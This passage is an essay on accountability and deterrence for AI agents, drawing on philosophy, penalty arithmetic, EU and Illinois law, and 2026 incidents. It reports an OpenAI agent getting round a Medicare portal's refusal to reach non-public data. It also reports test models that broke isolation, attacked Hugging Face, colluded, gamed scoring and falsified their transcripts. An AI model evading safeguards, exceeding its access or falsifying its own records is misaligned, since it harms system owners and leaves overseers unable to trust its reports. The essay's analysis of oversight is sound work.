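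Averages can hide the same problem. Suppose nine of ten clinics each get a benefit of 1 from obeying a rule and 0 from breaking it, while the tenth gets 0 from obeying and 5 from breaking it. The average benefit is 0.9 for obeying and 0.5 for breaking, so under the model the violation counts as automatically punished. But the tenth clinic knows its own position and has an incentive to break the rule.

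### Punishing someone nobody has identified

In the auction, nobody else, including the auctioneer, learns that the bidder lied, because only she knows what the painting is worth to her. Her punishment is anonymous. Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2012), in *Accountability and Identifiability*, explain that evidence and judgment are more closely tied to identity than punishment is. By defining accountability through punishment, they hoped to avoid imposing identity systems that online life has so far done without.

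Lampson's proposal for spam achieves something similar by punishing the sender through an intermediary. An unknown sender attaches a link certified by a third party, such as Amazon or the US Postal Service. If the recipient considers the message spam, they can click the link to make the sender give a dollar to charity, without needing to know who the sender is. A clinic could offer patients a similar button to press if they got no urgent appointment, and an intermediary would charge whichever firm had agreed to pay.

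Identifying some of the violators may also be enough for deterrence. DISSENT, a protocol for anonymous group messaging, guarantees that if several participants disrupt an exchange, at least one of them will be exposed. Nobody knows in advance which one, so each has reason to hesitate.

These arrangements are useful, but they fall far short of giving an account. The charge might lead the clinic to improve its agent, but the patient who pressed the button would still not know why she got no appointment.

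### Whether "deterrence" is the better word

*Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* acknowledges that people take "accountable" to mean standing up to be counted, with some formal judgment and no anonymity, and may resist a technical definition that requires neither. The paper also cites the political scientist Richard Mulgan, for whom the core of accountability is being called to account by an authority. Mulgan considers it contestable whether that core includes sanctions, but he thinks calling someone to account seems incomplete if nothing is put right. Feigenbaum and colleagues therefore ask security researchers to consider using "deterrence" as the general term and to decide which forms of it should be called accountability.

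They rejected the economists' term "incentive compatibility" because its standard form is too demanding. It requires that participants who know their own circumstances gain nothing by breaking the rule, and the tenth clinic would fail that test. In the formal paper they say that their mathematics would still hold under another name, with "accountability" reserved for mediated punishment of identifiable people. They nevertheless kept the word in the title of their 2020 monograph, and a later keynote on the same work proposes a "punishment-focused view" of accountability.

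"Deterrence" seems the better word for the general idea. It describes the auction accurately and leaves "accountability" for relationships where somebody can complain or ask questions.

### How large a penalty has to be

Whether a penalty deters violations depends on its size and the chance of detection. Suppose a deployer gains 100 by skipping a safety check on its AI agent, and keeps the gain even if the regulator catches it. With a chance of detection *p* and a penalty *F*, skipping the check is worth 100 − *pF* on average, so the penalty deters only if *F* exceeds 100/*p*. If better logging raises the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.8, this threshold falls from 500 to 125.

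| Chance of detection | Minimum penalty if the deployer keeps the gain | Minimum penalty if it must also repay the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 125 | 25 |

The last column subtracts 100 from each penalty because that part repays the gain. The calculation assumes that the deployer knows the chance of detection, cares only about money and is indifferent to risk. A penalty of 125 will not deter a deployer that thinks the chance of detection is 0.1 when it is 0.8.

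Logging serves deterrence by raising *p*, but only if somebody reads the log and acts on it. If nobody opens the logs, no penalty is large enough to deter anyone from skipping the check. If the log would reveal the skipped check in 80 per cent of cases and the regulator opens only one log in four, the chance of a penalty falls to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and the penalty must again exceed 500.

Logs also help by protecting deployers that did the check. Deterrence depends on how much breaking the rule raises the expected penalty. If the regulator penalises 80 per cent of deployers that skip the check and wrongly penalises 10 per cent of those that do it, skipping raises the probability of a penalty by 0.7, and the penalty must exceed about 143 to deter. If the regulator penalises both groups equally often, skipping the check is always cheaper.

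However, the deployer usually controls the log. Suppose the penalty is 300, and the chance of detection is 0.8 with a log and 0.2 without one. A deployer that skips the check and leaves the log on gains 100 but expects to lose 240 in penalties. If it also switches off the log, it expects to lose only 60, leaving a net gain of 40. To deter this, the regulator would need a separate penalty for missing logs that costs the deployer more than 40 on average.

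Website access logs help deter search engines from ignoring site owners' requests. The owner of a website can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that search engines should not index. Nothing enforces the list, but the server's access log shows which search engine visited which page. If a search engine ignores the list, the owner can bar it from the site, and if the search engine is well known, the violation makes the news. Showing a violation requires both the file and the log, because the log records which pages a search engine read but not which ones the owner had asked it to avoid.

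Recording more also reduces privacy. Feigenbaum and colleagues admit that nobody wants every mouse click recorded and checked against a privacy policy, and that it is unclear how to prove compliance without such a record. The clinic's log contains its patients' symptoms, so a regulator that demanded fuller logs to raise *p* would also expose more of what patients had written in confidence.

### Accountability without a penalty

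The size of the fine depends on the deployer's gain, regardless of what the patient suffered, and the money may go to the state. Feigenbaum and colleagues describe compensation for victims as a complement to punishment, so it is not part of their definition.

Chopra and Singh argue that accountability does not entail sanctioning. It helps people decide whom to sanction, since one would not normally blame somebody for something they were not accountable for. Their example is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when US stock markets behaved abnormally. Investigators found that no firm had broken any rules and identified a complex pattern of trading as the potential cause. A breach would probably have led to sanctions, but the rules defined what each firm was accountable for whether or not anyone punished it.

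The two definitions differ on a clinic that is closing for good, with no money left to fine and no reputation to lose, and has promised a patient an appointment on its last day. If nobody can make the clinic worse off for breaking that promise, it is not accountable under the deterrence definition. Under Chopra and Singh's definition, it still owes her the appointment, and an explanation if it fails to provide one. This is closer to how people ordinarily speak of promises, although her standing may not help her in practice.

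Deterrence can also discourage the justified breaches that Chopra and Singh want to allow. If the penalty made every missed appointment unprofitable, a physician would have a reason to keep an appointment even when she was needed for an urgent case. The regulator could avoid this by hearing her explanation before deciding whether to punish her, which requires a forum.

### Usefulness as the wrong kind of reason

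*"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism* (Miller, 2014) sets out Stephen Darwall's objection to deriving accountability from the benefits of punishment. Darwall argues that holding someone accountable means making a demand with the authority to make it. Good results might give people a reason to want that authority, but they do not show that anybody has it. He concludes that desirability is "a reason of the wrong kind" for holding someone responsible.

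A competitor of the clinic's software provider might jam the clinic's phone lines whenever the clinic's agent fails an urgent patient. This could well make the clinic more careful. In the formal model, the jamming would count as punishment, since the violation caused it and it leaves the clinic worse off. For Darwall, the benefit to patients does not show that the competitor had the standing to hold the clinic to account.

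Darwall extends the argument to obligation itself. He follows John Stuart Mill, who held that people call an act wrong only if they think the person ought to be punished for it somehow, even if only by their own conscience. If obligation implies accountability, good outcomes alone cannot establish an obligation either. That is a problem for most arguments for consequentialism, the family of theories that judge conduct by its results. Miller points out that Darwall is objecting to these arguments and could accept a consequentialist theory supported in another way, for instance by showing that people in a fair initial position would agree to it. In *From the Second Person*, an interview with 3:AM, Darwall describes his claims as primarily about moral concepts such as duty and obligation.

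Indirect consequentialists can reply that they use results to choose the rules or practices, and then judge each case by the rules. A legislature might introduce fines for missed urgent appointments because fines make them less common, while the regulator fines a particular clinic because it broke the rule. Darwall answers that this "just seems to postpone the difficulty", since the whole practice is still justified by its usefulness for some outside goal.

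In *Morality, Accountability and the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, Lott (2015) thinks this answer fails. He accuses Darwall of confusing being right to establish a practice with having a right to establish it. The legislature is right to introduce fines if doing so is the correct thing to do, and an indirect consequentialist can argue for that from the results. Whether it has a right to introduce them depends on its authority. Lott considers two ways of strengthening Darwall's argument and finds neither convincing against indirect consequentialism.

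Lott's distinction works well for public institutions. People commonly defend a system of fines by its effects without thinking that a regulator may fine anyone it would be useful to fine. The distinction does less to explain why the clinic should accept the legislature's authority, the kind of question that interests Darwall. Miller also shows that the philosopher P. F. Strawson, whom Darwall credits with the objection, was more sympathetic to arguments from results than Darwall suggests. Strawson thought that if some practices of blame and punishment turned out not to regulate behaviour as people believed, this could be a good reason to change or drop them.

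Feigenbaum and colleagues can accept most of this, because they define when a violator is punishable and offer no moral justification for punishing anyone. Darwall's objection applies to a regulator who adds that the clinic must answer for the missed appointment on the grounds that fining clinics works. Evidence that fines work can help the regulator decide how large they should be, but the regulator has to point to the promise or the law to say what the clinic did wrong.

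### Deterring an agent, its provider or its deployer

The participants in Feigenbaum and colleagues' model do not have to be human, so the clinic's AI agent could in principle be one. Somebody would first have to specify its utility function. This is easy for a simple scheduling program that always chooses the option with the highest score. If its designers subtract enough points for leaving an urgent patient without an appointment, it will avoid that option whenever a better one exists. But the designers have to penalize the right thing. If the program loses points only for messages it has itself labelled urgent, it may score best by labelling fewer messages urgent.

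It is much less clear what would count as a penalty for an agent built on a language model. A threat of deletion or retraining would deter the agent only if it anticipated the threat, treated it as worse than the alternative and chose differently. The formal model assumes that participants have utility functions and includes no experiment on whether any AI system responds to penalties this way. Anyone who relied on such threats would need evidence about the particular language model.

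The calculation applies more easily to the provider and the deployer, since both can compare costs in advance and lose money. The regulator still has to make the penalty fall on whoever makes the decision. Suppose the clinic saves 100 by skipping the safety check, with a 0.8 chance of a penalty of 200. Its expected loss is 160, which is more than it saves, so it should do the check. But if the provider has agreed to reimburse three-quarters of any penalty, the clinic pays only 50 when caught. Its expected loss falls to 40, and skipping the check becomes profitable. The provider now expects to lose 120 because of a decision it did not make. It could respond by inspecting the clinic's checks or by refusing to reimburse penalties for skipped ones.

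If the fault lies in the provider's software, fining the clinic helps only as far as the clinic can put pressure on the provider, by claiming under their contract or threatening to switch to another provider. A small clinic tied to one provider may be unable to do either. It would then be better for the regulator to penalise the provider directly, if the law allows it. To show who decided what, the regulator would need design records as well as the action log.

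## Whether accountability needs traceability, and whether traceability is enough

To penalise the provider, a regulator needs records showing that the fault lay in the provider's software. The patient can complain to the clinic without knowing anything about the software. Chopra and Singh rely on this kind of difference when they say that traceability helps people hold one another accountable but is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for accountability. By traceability they mean being able to tell who performed an action. Kroll uses the word more broadly to cover how and why people built a system, so a reader who has his meaning in mind may think their claim is bolder than it is.

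### Answering for what someone else did

Chopra and Singh use three short cases to argue that accountability does not require traceability. In one, a nurse leaks a patient's private information, and the patient holds the hospital accountable. The hospital itself owed the patient privacy, so the patient can complain even if nobody ever identifies the nurse. The nurse may also be accountable, but to the hospital as her employer, and the hospital would have to trace the leak to hold her accountable.

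In another case, a customer loses her internet connection and holds the network provider accountable, although an outside attacker or broken equipment caused the outage. The provider could trace the failure fully, find that it had done nothing wrong, and still have to answer for the connection it promised. If the contract excused outages caused by attackers, as it might, the provider would need records to defend itself, but the customer could still complain without any.

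In the remaining case, Alice gets Bob to act for her so that nobody can trace the act to her. Chopra and Singh hold that she remains accountable for whatever requirement she violated. This trick may protect her, but it may also lead to a heavier sanction for acting in bad faith.

This case is less convincing because it depends on which duty Alice had. Suppose she works at the clinic, and Bob sends a patient's file to a newspaper at her request. If Alice had committed to keeping the file private, the patient can call her to account as soon as the story appears, whoever sent the file. If the clinic had only prohibited her from disclosing it, the known facts point only to Bob. Alice may have been accountable all along on the standing definition, but nobody can call her to account until somebody connects her with Bob.

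Another reason not to make accountability depend on records is that the party being held accountable usually keeps them. If a clinic stopped being accountable once its log was gone, it could escape a patient's complaint by deleting the log.

### Expectations that nobody can check

Later in the same paper, Chopra and Singh seem to take back part of the claim. They write that an account-giver must be transparent about whatever it is accountable for, and that "accountability is meaningless" if the account-taker cannot observe it. In their example, a member firm of a stock exchange must test its trading software before connecting it to the market. The exchange cannot watch these tests. If it later holds an inquiry, the firm must produce the details, and after months or years only a record could supply them.

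The same passage is hard to reconcile with the hospital case. A patient notices when she gets no appointment, but if the nurse sold her records to a data broker, she might never find out and go on trusting the hospital. By the test of observability, the hospital's accountability to her would then be meaningless, yet the case is supposed to help show that accountability can survive without traceability.

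Both passages can be true if we distinguish observing a failure from tracing it to somebody. The exchange needs evidence of whether the firm tested its software, but it doesn't need to know which employee ran the tests. So accountability can require observability without requiring anyone to attribute actions to people.

"Meaningless" is still too strong. The hospital's promise of privacy guides its staff even when a breach would be hard to detect, and it gives the patient grounds for complaint once she learns of one. It would be more accurate to say that nobody can hold an account-giver to an expectation if nobody can find out whether it failed. This is still a serious concession, because finding out usually takes a record when the expectation concerns conduct that outsiders can't see, such as software testing.

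Breaux and colleagues, whose work on health-care regulations Chopra and Singh discuss, go further and make verification part of the definition. They call a requirement accountable if some mechanism exists to verify that it has been satisfied. A rule that passwords have at least eight characters would qualify if a program checked their length. Chopra and Singh reply that this definition makes the requirement accountable but leaves out the person. Somebody still has to answer for weak passwords, perhaps the operator who configured the program.

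### That it failed, who caused it, and why

A record may show that an expectation was not met, who caused the failure, or why it happened. People who disagree about whether accountability needs records are often thinking of different kinds of information, and the combination needed varies from case to case.

| Case | That an expectation failed | Who caused the failure | Why it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
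| Leak at the hospital | The patient needs to know, and may need a record to find out | The hospital needs to know, to deal with the nurse | The hospital needs to know, to prevent another leak |
| Network outage | The customer can see it | The provider needs to know if its contract excuses attacks | The provider needs to know, to repair the fault |
| Alice acts through Bob | The account-taker needs to know | The account-taker needs to know if Alice was only forbidden to act | The account-taker needs to know, to judge bad faith |
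| Untested trading software | The exchange needs a record of the tests | The exchange does not need to know | The exchange needs to know if the firm offers an excuse |
| Missed appointment | The patient can see it | The clinic needs to know, to claim against the provider | The clinic needs to know, to explain itself |

An account-taker usually needs to know only that an expectation was not met in order to complain. Causes and reasons become important when the account-giver has to explain. The 2021 definition emphasises calling for an explanation, so it is harder to combine with the claim about necessity than the 2014 definition is. A clinic without records can admit that it missed the appointment, apologise and find the patient a doctor. It is still accountable, but its account is poor because it cannot honestly tell her why the agent offered her nothing.

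Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This conflicts with the previous point less than it appears to, because they count assigning responsibility as part of accountability. Assigning responsibility takes far more evidence than the patient needs to complain that the clinic broke its promise, although some of that evidence can survive the loss of a log.

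An account-giver can also owe somebody the log itself. OpenAI (2026) reported that it had been dropping some entries from the audit logs it publishes for business customers. It had misconfigured one service while reorganising its software in November 2025, and an unrelated fault disrupted the monitoring that might have caught the mistake. OpenAI opened an incident in February 2026, after customers had complained. Anyone who assumed the logs were complete would have concluded that the missing actions never happened. Traceability failed in this case, but customers could still call the company to account for that failure. Similarly, if the clinic commits to keeping a log, it has to answer for a missing log as well as for the missed appointment.

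### The Flash Crash

Chopra and Singh say less about why traceability is not sufficient. Their best illustration is the 2010 Flash Crash, after which investigators could describe the trading but found no broken rule. Chopra and Singh write that a member firm answers to its exchange for every order sent under its trading codes, so attribution was not the obstacle. A fuller record would not have helped either, because it would have described the same permitted trades in more detail.

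That was the situation as they described it in 2014. A later finding that a trader had broken a rule would change the example but not the reasoning, because investigators could reach that finding only by comparing the trades with the rule.

Something similar could happen to the clinic's patient if three clinics used booking agents. Suppose each clinic promises that within 24 hours it will either see an urgent patient or refer her to another clinic. All three are full, so the agents refer her from one clinic to the next and back to the first, and after three days nobody has seen her. The combined logs would show every referral, and also that every clinic had kept its promise.

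Accountability was not missing in either case. The trading firms could have explained their orders, and the clinics their referrals, and a forum could have found that they had complied. The Flash Crash therefore shows only that a complete trace does not by itself identify a violation. People who think somebody should have answered for the crash need a new requirement, such as a limit on how fast a firm may sell into a falling market.

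### Evidence for a procedure

Two papers from 2026 make the case about AI agents more directly. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) first note that people use agents so they can stop watching every step. Checking then moves into the software around the agent, which sets its permissions, records its actions and determines when to pause. Like Bovens, they treat accountability as a procedure before a forum. They write that a log may supply evidence for that procedure, but "it is not the procedure itself".

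One study examined 63 public documents on AI agents (46 research papers and 17 other items, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks) and counted how many clearly described each safeguard. Monitoring traces were clearly described in 37. Only six documents made clear where the system stops for a check, four whether whoever validates the result is independent, and two how anyone repairs a mistake. Only one made clear how a user or affected person could challenge what an agent had done.

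Shi and DiFranzo's sample is not representative, because they chose documents with plenty of technical detail. They also say that a company may have controls it does not publish. A research paper introducing a new coding agent has little reason to describe a complaints procedure. Still, the counts suggest that someone copying published designs would learn much more about logging than about complaints.

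Their discussion of bookings applies closely to the clinic. An agent that changes one person's booking may cancel somebody else's. The operator can have a complete trace of this while the other person has no notice, no reference number and no way to get the mistake corrected. The clinic's agent might move a routine appointment to make room for an urgent patient, and log the change accurately. The patient with the routine appointment would still arrive to find the doctor busy, and she would have no reason to suspect an agent she never wrote to. Shi and DiFranzo think that a person in her position may need only a small part of the record: the action that affected her, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a route to correction. This would also expose far less about other patients than giving her the log.

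In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that at the companies building the most capable AI systems, a named person should own every consequential decision, with a record made before anyone acts on it. They argue that this record provides answerability, but that accountability also requires that the explanation can lead to a correction, a remedy, a change in the institution or a sanction.

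Rosenbacke and colleagues also say when a record should exist and who should write it. If a company logs an objection only after making its decision, the entry shows that somebody disagreed but not whether the objection could have changed the decision. The system that monitors an agent, not the agent itself, should write the record of what the agent did. They propose these measures by analogy with older practices, such as bank supervision, and admit that none of the theories they draw on establishes that the measures will work.

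### The Medicare portal

In two incidents from 2026 involving agents that OpenAI was testing or training internally, good records existed but the arrangements around them were weak.

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that, according to the deputy prime minister, the portal had refused the agent access to some information and the agent had found a way round the refusal. Ministers described the impact as minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

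On 23 November, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show who knew what. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises them.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public |
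| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

OpenAI therefore knew of the access for at least 29 days before it told the agency, and 83 days passed between the access and the email. OpenAI found the evidence by going back through what the documents call "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". That evidence had existed from the start, so the access was traceable throughout the summer, but this did not help the Australian government until someone at OpenAI searched the runs and sent the email.

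OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he conceded that OpenAI should have told the affected parties much sooner, and said it had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

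His reason suggests that traceability is not enough for accountability, since OpenAI put off giving an account while it improved its reconstruction. Kwon said the company had since learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. Records did help the agency once it had the email, because its staff could search their own logs to check whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described.

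It is less clear whether OpenAI violated a requirement by waiting. The Australian government plainly expected to hear earlier, and OpenAI accepted the criticism. But the government was still considering whether to make reporting such incidents compulsory, so in Chopra and Singh's terms early notice looks like an expectation that no institution had yet turned into a requirement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post based on official releases, reports that on 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One was to consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government did not publish the review's findings.

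HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's version of a press report, says that the agent broke no current law and that nobody expects OpenAI to face consequences. It also says that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation is therefore only weak evidence of innocence. Bovens would probably still count the hearing as accountability, because members of parliament questioned the company in public and its reputation suffered.

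Services Australia was both an account-taker from OpenAI and an account-giver to Australians. Before the public knew about the breach, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing about it without mutual consent. A company can therefore give one party a full and frank account without the public receiving it.

### Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July 2026, models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. The models then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems.

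Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) points out that, by OpenAI's own account, it discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had known that something was wrong without seeing OpenAI's logs, much as the clinic's patient knows that she has no appointment. Services Australia, like the patient whose records have leaked, depended on the other side to tell it that something was wrong.

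OpenAI invited outsiders to study what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. From these they worked out the order of the main events. They also found that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they were meant to be isolated, and that roughly 700 of those had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

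Some communication had taken place outside the records, parts of many transcripts were missing, and individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated when they happened. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small passages that agents had falsified as experiments, and the investigators could not rule out others they had missed. This supports Rosenbacke and colleagues' rule that an agent should not help write its own record. There was also so much material that the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

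Even so, the records showed what happened and which agents took part, but much less about why. The investigators could read the reasoning that agents had written down, but their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, and they could not run the main model involved. The Decoder reports METR's view that a thorough inquiry into causes would need access to the models, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. Even a complete action log contains only some of this.

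People inside OpenAI had also seen traces of the problem much earlier. Drawing on the company's technical report, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Rosenbacke and colleagues put the delay at about two months, because engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

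Hugging Face had the clearest claim to an explanation, because the agents had entered its systems. Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, also wrote to ask whether OpenAI knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). Their letter did not oblige OpenAI to reply, and Fortune adds that no US legislation required the company to disclose such incidents, though EU law might. As of 30 November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

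METR was not entitled to an account either, and got one because OpenAI agreed. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They also disclose that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgment calls in the drafting, though they stand by their findings. A regulator with a legal right to investigate would have less reason to worry about that. The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective, how well it had investigated, or whether its planned fixes would work. Hugging Face would need those answers to judge OpenAI's conduct as well as its agents'.

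## What laws and official principles require: records, explanations and audits

METR could study OpenAI's agents only because OpenAI agreed. A law can require a company to keep records, explain itself or admit an auditor without its agreement. But current rules rarely define accountability. Constantino (2025) points out in *Accountable AI* that the European Union's AI Act does not define it. One of the Act's recitals (introductory passages that explain a law) refers to an expert group's guidelines, which call for mechanisms to ensure responsibility for what AI systems do. Finding out which definition a rule puts into practice requires looking at who owes what to whom and who may complain.

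### Two general principles

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has adopted legally non-binding principles for AI. Under *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, those who develop, deploy or operate AI systems should be accountable for the systems' proper functioning. "To this end", they should make datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that people can analyse the systems' outputs and respond to inquiries. Like Kroll, the OECD treats records as a means to accountability.

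The commentary on the principle is closer to Chopra and Singh because it describes accountability as an expectation that guides conduct and allows people to explain their reasons. But it doesn't name an account-taker. The clinic could follow the principle by keeping excellent records, and the patient still wouldn't know whether she was entitled to inquire.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, is more definite. Article 5(2) uses "accountability" to mean the duty to comply with the law's basic principles and to be able to demonstrate compliance. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In our case that is the clinic, which must be able to prove that it handled her data properly. Constantino describes the opposite arrangement in Robodebt, an automated Australian system that miscalculated welfare overpayments.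 People who could not prove the system wrong ended up with a debt, until a court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019.

Under Article 30, most controllers must keep a record of their processing and show it to the data protection authority on request. This record includes the purposes of the processing and the categories of data, so it is far less detailed than an action log. Article 15 separately gives the patient a right to a copy of her own data, normally within a month. That copy should include her message and the agent's reply, and probably other log entries about her. If software alone made a decision that significantly affected her, she may also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

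She can complain to the authority, which has to tell her the outcome, and she can sue the clinic or claim compensation. The maximum fine for breaching the basic principles or people's rights is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to refusing to answer her request and to misusing her data, so the GDPR meets Lindberg's condition that silence should carry a penalty. However, the GDPR protects only her expectations about her data. A clinic that handled her message lawfully and then left her without a doctor for three days may have complied with it.

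### Logs under the AI Act

The AI Act places its main duties on providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, under the laws in Annex I. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. A program that only finds free appointment slots would probably not count as high-risk, but the clinic's agent also decides which messages are urgent, and a regulator could argue that this is triage. The logging duties below would apply to the clinic only if the agent is classified as high-risk.

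Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and the deployer's monitoring of its operation. These purposes all concern running the system safely. The article does not list answering complaints from people the system has affected, though the same entries may help with that.

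Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, providers have to work out which events are relevant, so a provider might argue that the agent's log complied even if it omitted appointment times. The article also doesn't mention making logs tamper-evident.

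*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual contents of such logs, including inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, are not enough to satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation or oversight. If the clinic's receptionist assumed that the agent was handling urgent messages and the agent had passed this one to her, a log of the agent's events might look normal. The paper's argument concerns how the law should be interpreted, and no court has ruled on it because the duty does not yet apply.

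Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If a patient first complains after seven months, both firms may already have lawfully deleted their logs. Authorities can obtain the provider's logs through a reasoned request, but the Act gives the patient no right to them, so she would have to rely on the GDPR.

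The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. According to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, logging becomes compulsory on 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III (previously 2 August 2026) and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I (previously 2 August 2027).

### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

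Article 85 allows any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act to complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. This right is wider than standing in Chopra and Singh's sense, because the next patient in the queue could complain about the clinic's logging even though nobody owed her anything. It is also weaker, because the authority need only take complaints into account and follow its own procedures. Unlike the GDPR, the article doesn't entitle the complainant to learn the outcome.

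Article 86 comes closest to what the patient wants. A person may ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a system in Annex III if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The clinic itself owes this explanation, and would need reasonably good records to give it.

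The article does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. It also applies only if there was a decision. Offering the patient Thursday looks like one, but if a spam filter blocked her message, the clinic could say that nobody made a decision. She also has to know that an AI system was involved. Article 26 addresses this by requiring deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

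Article 85 has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 86 is outside the chapter whose duties the Omnibus postponed, but it covers only systems that chapter classifies as high-risk. A patient who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would probably face a dispute over whether it covered any systems yet.

The Act provides EU-wide fines for breaches of its record-keeping duties, but not for refusing an explanation. Article 99 sets a ceiling of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of providers' and deployers' main duties, including those on logs. The ceiling for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1 per cent. In both cases, the higher figure applies to large firms and the lower to small ones. These ceilings do not cover breaches of Article 86, so national rules determine what sanction, in Lindberg's terms, a clinic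 faces for refusing the patient an explanation.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

American states have concentrated on the companies that build the most capable models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It applies to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The Act would not cover the clinic, nor would it cover the clinic's provider unless the provider had built a model on that scale.

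From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must address, but the developer chooses most of its content. A developer could therefore promise less, as the clinic could, but this is harder to do quietly because it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

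The developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, a duty that has no counterpart in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with these requirements, and describes any material deviation and the reason for it. The report must also examine internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

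The Act doesn't require developers to keep action logs. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, which could include logs, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must keep the full audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. It sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general and publishes one on its website. The forum that decides whether to penalise the developer may therefore see less than the auditor did.

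Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has happened. OpenAI's delay in telling Services Australia about the Medicare portal would probably not have broken this rule, because most of the Act's incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

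Members of the public can report incidents too. The authorities must review developers' reports but "may" review those from the public. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Even if the state were certain to detect a first violation, the fine alone would not deter a developer that stood to gain more than $1 million from it, though bad publicity might add to the deterrent.

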